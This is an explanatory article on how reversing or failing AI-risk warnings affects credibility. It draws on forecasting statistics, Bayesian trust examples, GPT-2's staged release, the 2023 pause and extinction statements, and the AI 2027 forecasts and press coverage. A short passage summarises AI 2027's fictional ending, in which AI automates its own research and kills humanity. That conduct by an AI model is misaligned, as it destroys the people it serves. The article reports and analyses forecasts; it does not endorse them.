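# Reputational costs of reversing public urgency messaging on AI risk

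## What reversing a warning means and why it might cost credibility

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence usually claim both that it could do very serious harm and that little time remains to prevent it. An urgency message is a public statement that serious danger from AI is near and that action is needed now. Researchers, company executives, advocacy groups and politicians have all issued such messages, and because AI progress is hard to predict, some have later had to change what they said about how near the danger is. A reversal is a public change of this kind, in either direction. A retreat is a reversal towards less urgency, and an escalation is a move from reassurance or a mild warning to an urgent one. Either may damage the speaker's credibility. The practical worry is that the speaker will lose persuasive power, meaning how far their next warning changes what an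 audience believes or does.

Most urgency messages rest on a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The usual level is artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. A full timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years, and people shorten it to a single date in two different ways. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Take an invented forecaster who puts 15% on AGI arriving in 2027, 12% on 2028, 10% on 2029, 8% on 2030 and 6% on 2031, and leaves the other 49% for later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2031. The same forecaster thinks it 85% likely that 2027 will pass without AGI, so a headline built on the mode will probably look wrong even if the forecast is perfectly sound. (The scenario *AI 2027*, published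 in 2025, took its title from a most likely year and not from a median.)

### Failed, revised and misreported warnings

Suppose a researcher says in 2026 that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, that does not refute the forecast, which left a 30% chance of this outcome. But few listeners are likely to remember the 30%, so the warning will probably look to them like a failure.

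Suppose the researcher lowers the figure to 30% in the middle of 2027, after a slow year. This is a retreat, but the prediction hasn't failed because its date hasn't passed. Or suppose the researcher only ever said 20%, and a newspaper reported that a leading expert expects AGI by 2028. When the year ends without AGI, readers see a failed prediction that the researcher never made. These cases can overlap. If the researcher then repeats the original 20%, readers of the newspaper will mistake the correction for a retreat.

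Critics can call all of these "crying wolf," although only the failed warning is a false alarm, meaning a warning followed by no event. Some specialists would narrow the charge further. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, a thesis on Australian bushfire warnings, quotes the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, who compares a well-made warning to fire insurance: the policy was not a mistake just because the house didn't burn down. Sandman suspects that the warnings most likely to wear an audience out are really predictions. This distinction may persuade only methodical listeners, but it helps identify the problem for AI, where the most quotable part of an urgency message is often a predicted date.

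The damage to credibility also depends on the audience. The general public mostly hears AI warnings second-hand, in headlines and conversation. Officials must decide whether to commit money and political capital to them. Technical experts can check the reasoning behind a date, and supporters have often given time, donations or a career to the cause. Dilek Önkal, in a section of the review *Forecasting* (2020), distinguishes "experienced" credibility, which comes from past dealings with a source, from "presumed" credibility, and reports that the first does more to make people accept a forecast. Experts and supporters have more of this experience because they have followed the speaker for years. Among everyone else, reputations spread largely through what *How online misinformation works* (2025) calls gossip, meaning talk about an absent third party. A misreported warning should therefore do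 most of its damage among people who never read the original.

### The four outcomes of a warning

Weather services have the most developed way of scoring warnings. They ask whether anyone issued a warning and whether the event happened, which gives four outcomes:

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss (a missed alarm) | Correct silence |

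Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, give the two formulas that the US National Weather Service applies to these counts:

- false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)
- probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses)

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy cries "wolf" when there is none, and the villagers ignore him when a wolf really comes. If he raises two false cries before the true one, his false alarm ratio is 2/3, or 67%. His probability of detection is 1/1, or 100%, because he cried out the one time a wolf came. Neither measure includes the times he was correctly silent. The false alarm *rate* does, because it divides false alarms by all the occasions when no wolf came. Writers confuse the two names often enough that one group of weather researchers published a corrigendum in 2009 titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm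 Ratio?"

AI warnings fit this table badly. Anyone can check a tornado warning afterwards because it names an area and a period, but many AI warnings name neither. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the result looks the same as a false alarm. If a warning of human extinction proved correct, nobody would be left to credit the speaker. Even for tornadoes, Trainor and colleagues note that the Weather Service has no means of telling people that a false alarm occurred, and the residents they surveyed defined "false alarm" in widely differing ways.

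A warner can have a high false alarm ratio without having done anything wrong. Roulston and Smith (2004) illustrate this with a cost calculation in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering a cry costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs it $600. Answering is therefore worth it whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 60/600, or 10%. An honest boy should cry out at anything above 10%, and up to 90% of his cries could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the story stopped answering at about 67%.

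Roulston and Smith then assume that false alarms make the villagers less likely to respond. In their simplest version, the chance that people respond to a warning equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster will issue one, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets a response one time in ten. If responding costs little compared with the possible loss, and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. That is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. An audience that dislikes false alarms can therefore give an honest forecaster a reason to keep quiet about a danger that is well worth acting on. Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters state probabilities and let listeners decide what to do.

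### Breznitz and the false alarm effect

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings were false alarms. Research on it generally goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who called it the false alarm effect and studied it in the laboratory in *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to Mackie, Breznitz told participants that they would receive an intense, unavoidable electric shock and let them watch a clock so they knew when it was due. They had not felt the shock beforehand. Breznitz then cancelled the threat and measured fear through heart rate and skin conductivity.

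Breznitz found that participants' fear rose when they were threatened and fell when the threat was cancelled, and that a false alarm left them less afraid of a later threat. The false alarm reduced fear more when the cancelled threat had seemed more probable, and when the new threat resembled the old one. Telling participants why the threat had been cancelled did not restore its credibility.

These results may apply to AI, where one warning about the next powerful model can sound much like the one before. But Breznitz measured bodily fear of a contrived shock, and fear can fade while belief remains. Later writers on disasters also disagree with Breznitz about explanations. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London, Mackie advises agencies that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. Studies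 of real tornado and hurricane warnings have produced mixed results on whether the effect exists.

### A worked example

A cry-wolf effect can occur without fear. A calm audience that reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, will also discount a source whose warnings fail. The following numbers are invented.

An audience thinks there is a 60% chance that a source is reliable, in which case events happen as often as the source says. It gives the other 40% to the source being alarmist, in which case events happen 5% of the time whatever the source says. The source now announces a 90% chance of a dangerous event within the year. The audience's belief in the danger is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by trust:

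0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

The year passes and nothing happens. With a reliable source that had a 10% chance, and with an alarmist one a 95% chance. The probability that the source is reliable is now

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14

If the source says 90% again, the audience's belief in the danger is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 17%. A second failed warning multiplies the odds by the same factor and lowers trust to roughly 2%. The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation for a source that says 20%.

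| | Trust, if source says 90% | Belief in danger | Trust, if source says 20% | Belief in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | 60% | 56% | 60% | 14% |
| After one failure | 14% | 17% | 56% | 13% |
| After two failures | 2% | 6% | 52% | 13% |

Confidence persuades far more at first and loses far more later. The 90% source begins with four times the effect of the 20% source and ends with about half of it. It would take about thirteen failures in a row at 20% to do as much harm to trust as a single failure at 90%. (Success pays too: if the event had followed the first 90% warning, trust would have risen to 96%.)

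In the example, a source can also lose trust because someone else exaggerated its warning. If the source says 20% and the audience hears 90%, one quiet year lowers trust from 60% to 14%, when accurate reporting would have lowered it only to 56%. If the press then reports the next 20% warning accurately, the audience will put the danger at about 7% instead of 13%.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sets out a general theory with the same core, in which a listener starts with some trust in a source's account of its evidence and revises that trust after each signal. One important simplification in the invented audience is that its trust does not change until the outcome is known. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested models in which the claim itself counts as evidence about the speaker.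 Their participants read, for instance, that a nurse had recommended either Valium or plenty to drink for a severe cough. People revised their view of the source according to how expected the claim was. An urgency message may therefore reduce the source's credibility as soon as it is released, among people who find the danger far-fetched, even if the message is never reversed.

One of the models that Collins and colleagues discuss allows for "anti-reliable" sources, whose statements a listener takes as evidence for the opposite. They suggest this could help explain political polarisation. To a listener who sees a source of AI warnings this way, a more confident warning would make the danger seem less likely.

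### Shared reputation

Audiences often judge a whole group rather than a single speaker. Shared reputation is the credibility a group gains or loses through what some of its members say. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of professional forecasters, one participant complained that after a few bad forecasts people dismiss the reliable ones too: "All forecasts get tarred with the same brush." Eiser and White (2006) reported some experimental support for this, which they called preliminary, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. When a particular doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller degree, in doctors generally.

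If the same holds for people who warn about AI, the incentives favor confident, early predictions over cautious ones. A group that predicts an early date gets most of the attention if the date makes news. If the date passes, the group shares the loss of credibility with everyone else who warns about AI, which can include cautious forecasters who made no error.

### When a reversal might help

Retreating from a warning before its predicted date gives the audience different evidence from a failed prediction, and under Bayes' rule it can raise or lower trust. The direction depends on which kind of source the audience thinks is more likely to revise. If the audience with 60% trust believes that a reliable source would publicly correct itself half the time in such circumstances and an alarmist one a fifth of the time, a retreat raises trust to 79%, because the correction looks like candour. If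 the two figures are swapped, because the audience sees moving dates as a habit of alarmists, the same retreat lowers trust to 38%.

Retreating from a warning also changes what the audience will later count as a failure. Suppose a source lowers its estimate from 90% to 20%, and the predicted event doesn't happen that year. If the audience has accepted the new figure, the source loses only the little credibility it would lose after any 20% warning. If the audience remembers the 90%, the source loses as much as if it had never lowered the estimate. A source that postponed its date every year would never technically fail, but a sensible audience would begin to treat the postponements themselves as failures.

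Being candid about a reversal may earn some trust. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, found that trust depends on openness as well as on skill at telling danger from safety and a tendency to assume danger when unsure. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2023), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, also treat trust in a communicator's motives as separate from trust in their competence. Communicators who retract a warning admit an error of competence, but they may reassure people about their motives. The shepherd boy could not defend himself this way because, in the usual telling, he lied. According to *How online misinformation works*, lies and honest mistakes damage reputations differently. Whether critics see an AI warning as a mistake or a fundraising tactic could matter more than the size of the error.

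Silence and reassurance are also risky. Silence can lead to a missed alarm, which is an event that no warning preceded, and a speaker who escalates after months of reassurance has to explain why the earlier message was wrong. Sandman, in Mackie's account, calls over-reassurance the "evil twin" of warning fatigue and thinks it mostly does harm, because it lulls people into apathy about real problems. He also thinks overstating how probable or imminent a disaster is damages credibility much more than overstating how bad it would be.

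The best warning policy depends on whether false alarms or missed events reduce trust more, which is an empirical question. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes a simulated flood-warning system in which public trust falls by a set amount after each kind of error. When a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a missed flood, the best policy was to warn only when a flood was fairly probable. When missed floods reduced trust more, the best threshold was different, and the choice of threshold mattered more as the forecasts became more accurate.

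## AI warnings in 2019 and 2023: GPT-2, the pause letter and the charge of crying wolf

Most AI warnings are too vague to check against what happened, as weather services do with tornado warnings. OpenAI's 2019 warning about its language model GPT-2 is a partial exception, because it concerned one system and a short list of misuses. Critics still cite it when an AI company calls a new model dangerous, often overstating what OpenAI claimed.

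### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research lab, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more. But even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

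OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release a much smaller version of GPT-2 but withhold the full model, the training data and the code. OpenAI feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive social media posts. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today," and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model could only delay the release of a similar one.

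In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. This was the closest thing to a retreat in the episode, although OpenAI still thought the full model much riskier than the version it released that month, which had about 350 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million in August. OpenAI reported that by then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also cited work by researchers at Cornell, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles selected by a person credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

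OpenAI still released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Readers in the Cornell surveys rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the August version. Another partner, a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

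The evidence that this was a false alarm is weaker than it seems. For those nine months the public couldn't download the version OpenAI was most worried about, so the lack of misuse is a poor guide to what an immediate release would have done.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, reassessed it five years on in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that arrived far later. The misuses OpenAI had seen as "imminent and significant" turned out to be further off and, so far, less significant. The most disruptive use had probably been low-grade text that people mass-produced for money, which wasn't on the list. Clark also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but it had nothing comparable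 to support its claim about impersonation.

If Clark is right, OpenAI correctly identified the kinds of harm but got the timing and scale wrong. The announcement didn't say when the harm would occur, but one of its writers says they believed the danger was close, and readers could reasonably have inferred that.

Clark describes another drawback, which has little to do with credibility. Withholding GPT-2 seems to have encouraged other groups to build and publish similar models, partly from a desire to "prove us wrong." Clark suspects there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply released it. The experience also changed which policies he would advocate. By 2024 he disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, and preferred a few measures that would make sense however the technology turned out, including government monitoring of AI progress, which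 the GPT-2 announcement had also recommended.

### "Too dangerous to release"

Critics objected within weeks. The digital-rights group EFF said OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better and warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky. Others suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). An open letter in the AI magazine The Gradient, titled *OpenAI*, asked the company to publish the model and mentioned a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release."

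Many people now remember that phrase as OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 news article, opens by stating that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release." Those words don't appear in the February announcement. The paraphrase has some basis, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse presumably thinks releasing it would be dangerous. But it leaves out OpenAI's doubts about its own decision and the fact that the danger was fake news and spam. After several years of extinction warnings, someone reading the phrase today could easily think OpenAI had feared a catastrophe.

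In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's "apparent power," and attributed it to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly. According to Nolan, Brundage said that none of the caution had rested on that belief, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for being cautious at the time. He thought the new account set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly worried that people who remember only that OpenAI "looked silly" will draw the wrong lesson and respond too late next time.

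Another warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at breaking into software. This warning had far better evidence behind it. The Decoder lists thousands of serious security flaws that the model had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, compared with two by its predecessor.

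About two months later Anthropic put the technology on general sale with added safeguards, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the sequence to 2019. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Clark and two other Anthropic founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of using the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Marcus doesn't discuss the security flaws in the post. He argues from who the founders are and what they did in 2019, as one would expect if an old warning can lower trust in a new one. But one commentator can't show how common that reaction is. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the eleven organisations that became partners in Anthropic's restricted program, so at least some expert audiences took the warning seriously.

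### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The warnings became much broader in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to force the labs to stop if they didn't do so quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

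The pause letter calls for urgent action but is vague about when harm would come. It presents the gravest dangers as questions, such as whether people should build minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." OpenAI had earlier suggested that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need outside review and slower growth. The letter responds, "That point is now." It mentions GPT-4 only as the threshold for the pause, and its signers were not claiming that GPT-4 itself would cause a disaster.

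Nine days later the Future of Life Institute answered critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which sounded noticeably less certain. The Institute said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected," and added that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It also expected the new rules it wanted to take longer than six months. The six months were therefore never an estimate of when danger would arrive, although a casual reader could have taken them for one. No such pause took place, and that reader would have seen the six months pass without a catastrophe.

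On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the second statement, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories. The statement gave no date or probability and named no particular system. In the accompanying press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of what "future AIs" could do.

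The statement was exaggerated from the start, in part by its organisers. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War," but two dangers can both deserve to be global priorities without being equally large. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, linked the warning to worries about the latest chatbots. By October 2026 the statement was also being read as a prediction with a deadline. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the anti-AI campaign Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) complained that technology leaders had for years been calling "unimaginable risks" imminent, and linked those words to a newspaper report on the May 2023 statement. Jones then observed that none of this had come to pass, though the statement gave no reason to expect it to by then.

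### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI and shared a Turing Award for it. Both had thought superhuman AI was a long way off, and their expertise made that view reassuring. In the spring of 2023, both said publicly that they had been wrong. They are the main AI example of people who had been calm and then raised the alarm.

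Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away," as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reports. His new range was roughly 5 to 20 years. TechPowerUp (2023) quotes him saying that current systems were not more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but soon might be. Hinton had already spoken about AI's potential for harm while at Google, according to WHDH, a Boston television station, so the change was less abrupt than the headlines made it look.

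Bengio's change took longer. He had what TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* calls a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and he spent that winter and much of the spring adjusting to it. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his work and hadn't paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that many experts thought superhuman abilities could arrive in a few years, "but it could also be decades."

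Neither of them seems to have lost much standing by escalating. The Center for AI Safety put their names first in its press release. In November 2023 the British government commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the science of advanced AI, which the newsletter Obsolete compares to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Other researchers weren't necessarily persuaded. Bengio wrote the August essay partly to work out why leading scientists with similar values still disagreed so strongly. He opened it by disowning a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work.

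Nobody seems to have measured how far the public trusted Hinton or Bengio before and after they changed their minds, so any explanation of how they were received is partly a guess. Both already had enormous reputations. Both could also point to ChatGPT, which anybody could try, as a reason for the change. And the admission seemed to go against their own interests, because both were saying that their life's work might prove dangerous. Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears, since he was 75, said it was time to retire, and denied that he had left in order to criticise the company. A less eminent forecaster who had no such visible evidence to point to might have been received much less warmly.

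### A warning about the warnings

Some people who shared these fears thought the campaign might be succeeding too early. In mid-2023 one of them, who thought dangerous AI was more than ten years away, described how the alarm could backfire. In this scenario, it is 2028 and humanity has not gone extinct. AI has brought large benefits and some of the ordinary harms its critics predicted, such as bias and misinformation. The "2023 furore" looks silly, as environmental forecasts did after their dates passed, and politicians who took up the cause are embarrassed. If the real danger is only then approaching, the people who warn about it will have to persuade officials who feel they have already been misled.

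This writer wanted advocates to say openly that they didn't know when the danger would come and that it might well be more than a decade away. The writer also thought they needed to plan for how their political allies would cope with a backlash, and to avoid antagonising researchers working on present-day harms, because those researchers were likely to look right in five years.

Others replied that the scenario was unlikely. They argued that even if the most dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years off, people would keep seeing AI improve and produce impressive results, so they wouldn't dismiss the early warnings as silly. Some countered that impressive and apparently harmless products would make the warnings look worse, because people would enjoy the benefits and conclude that the pessimists had tried to delay something good.

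By 2026 AI was finding security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, so the technology had certainly kept advancing. But Marcus and Jones both made the crying-wolf charge that same year. Evidently, critics will still attack a warning during rapid progress if the predicted harm hasn't happened. The writer's original scenario, in which dangerous AI is still far away in 2028, can't be tested until then.

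### Roose, Guo and the search for a failed prediction

At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in late 2024, two members of a panel on AI made the charge in different forms. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, wasn't worried about extinction because people had once feared the same from "everything from trains to electricity." Kevin Roose, a Times columnist who was moderating, said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, with the public starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world."

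Guo's version blames today's warners for other people's false alarms. A supporter of AI safety argued in an early 2025 reply that it also gets the history wrong. Victorian doctors did speculate that train travel caused madness, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after a lineman died in them, but the supporter could find no credible expert who thought either technology would end the world. Physicists reassured the few people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, whereas some of the most prominent AI experts are raising the alarm themselves.

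Roose's charge is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what AI safety advocates themselves have said. The same supporter answered that almost none of them had made a specific prediction of catastrophe that later proved false, and asked on Twitter for counterexamples. None of the replies provided one. The supporter admitted that this was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and they leaned towards one side.

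The collection does include some embarrassing claims. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, said that models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released larger models by then. The protest group StopAI reportedly claimed that every model above the same threshold risked causing extinction, then removed the claim from its website. If the report is accurate, StopAI's claim is the clearest case of crying wolf in the collection, although the group is on the fringe of the movement.

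The 2019 and 2023 statements allow a fairer test, because they are the ones critics actually cite:

| | Date given for harm | System said to be dangerous | Harm feared | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | None | GPT-2 and systems like it | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Yes, about the decision to withhold |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None, but the pause should start immediately | Unnamed successors to GPT-4 | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control | Little in the letter, more in the later FAQ |
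| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | None | Extinction | None |

The reply holds up on extinction. Neither of the 2023 statements contained a prediction that the next model would end the world, so the release of that model without disaster couldn't refute them. Hinton had given a range, but it runs until 2043, and within two years critics were accusing him of crying wolf. The reply is less convincing on GPT-2, because OpenAI named a model and some fairly specific harms, and Clark concedes that it expected them too soon.

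The reply also relies on a distinction between asking for strict rules and predicting disaster without them. The distinction is logically correct, but many listeners won't make it. People who hear that the labs must stop immediately will usually infer that the speaker thinks something terrible is close, and the 2023 statements gave no probability to correct that impression.

Leaving out the date can also damage credibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has repeatedly refused to give timelines, and the reply concedes that people have every right to be suspicious when forecasters can postpone a predicted disaster forever. It adds that if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

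## AI 2027 and its revised forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI warning with a date attached, is a story that describes in detail how AI might overtake people by the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the five authors, who included the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Their small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has since publicly revised its forecasts several times, first towards later dates and then back towards earlier ones.

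### What the scenario predicted

In the story, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company in 2027 and then automates AI research. Each system helps build a smarter successor, a process the authors call an intelligence explosion. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The authors added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

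News reports about the forecasts have often mixed up three milestones:

- **Automated coding:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. (The 2025 version, "superhuman coder," was slightly more demanding.)
- **AGI:** the project uses a strict definition, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- **Superintelligence:** AI vastly better than the best people.

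A company could automate coding years before anyone builds AGI, so a date for one milestone is not a date for another.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. That makes it strictly a forecast rather than an urgency message, but a story in which everyone may be dead in five years is hard not to read as a warning. It reached people AI researchers rarely reach. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

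In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten on launch day, Alexander asked whether the team really expected events to move as fast as the scenario described, and answered "Sort of no." Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. His coauthors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario," meaning roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

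Anyone who took the title as the date by which the authors expected AGI was therefore wrong from the day it was published. Alexander explained this on his blog, but the scenario's front page did not carry a plain statement about modes and medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The authors say they had stressed their uncertainty several times in the original text.

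Some people who fear AI as much as the authors do disliked the title *AI 2027*. One of them thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025, and that some of that credibility belonged to other people warning about AI. One of the authors has since said that the shortlisted title *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. A more sympathetic outsider thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody will hold the title against the authors if AI has visibly transformed things by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped if it hasn't. That seems right at the extremes, but there is a large middle ground in which AI is advancing very fast and still can't do everything a top expert can. In that case, critics would often cite the year against the authors.

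Parts of the story other than its dates are also unlikely. Its AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland recalled that the team gave this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. A story with many such details will be wrong about some of them even if the year is right.

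### A critique of the model

Alongside the scenario the project published a quantitative model of when coding would be automated. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic took it apart at length. One version of the model extrapolated AI's "time horizon," the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model allowed for growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose, to use a round number, that the first doubling takes 5 months. All the doublings that could ever happen then fit into

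5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On the chosen curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after about four years, wherever it started. The starting point makes little difference before then either. A system whose time horizon starts a quarter as long as another's needs twelve doublings to reach the target instead of ten, but it arrives only about three months later. The critic objected that the early date came mostly from the choice of curve and very little from the data, and that several other curves fitted the same few data points but gave very different dates.

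Lifland agreed with some of this, disagreed about method, and promised several changes to the write-up. The project paid the critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but still held that superhuman coding by 2027 was a serious possibility. In July Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

AI 2027 could concede this much without abandoning its forecast because the forecast had never relied entirely on the model. When the model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coding, Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for unknown errors. This makes the forecast more robust but harder for outsiders to check, since part of it is one person's judgement.

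### The retreat and the headlines

Kokotajlo began pushing back his AGI forecast before the scenario was published. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, traces his median forecast over eight years. His median was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI would still have several gaps to close between doing well on tests and automating real work. By August 2025 his median was the end of 2029. In November he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though." In January 2026 his median was December 2030, about two and a half years later than when the scenario was published.

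Kokotajlo pushed his median back by less than four years, a small change compared with his earlier revisions, which had brought it forward by decades. His forecasts imply a median of about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030.

Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it appeared, saw the November post as a capitulation. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. This was an exaggeration, since a median of around 2030 means the chance of AGI arriving this decade is close to even.

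The mainstream press covered the revised forecasts in January, after the project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian's report, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began with the news that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom." It reported that he and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer." According to Inc's headline, he predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but in the AI 2027 scenario this happens in 2030, and in only one of the two endings.

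The AI Futures Project responded by listing errors in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of 2027. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post, had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date from the new model based on median settings, which exaggerates the delay. If the old forecast's most likely year was 2027 and its median was 2028, comparing the new median with 2027 overstates the delay by a year. The same newspapers had also credited Kokotajlo with dates that came from Lifland's settings, the default on the project's website. This error was larger, because Lifland expects everything later. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at the time was late 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

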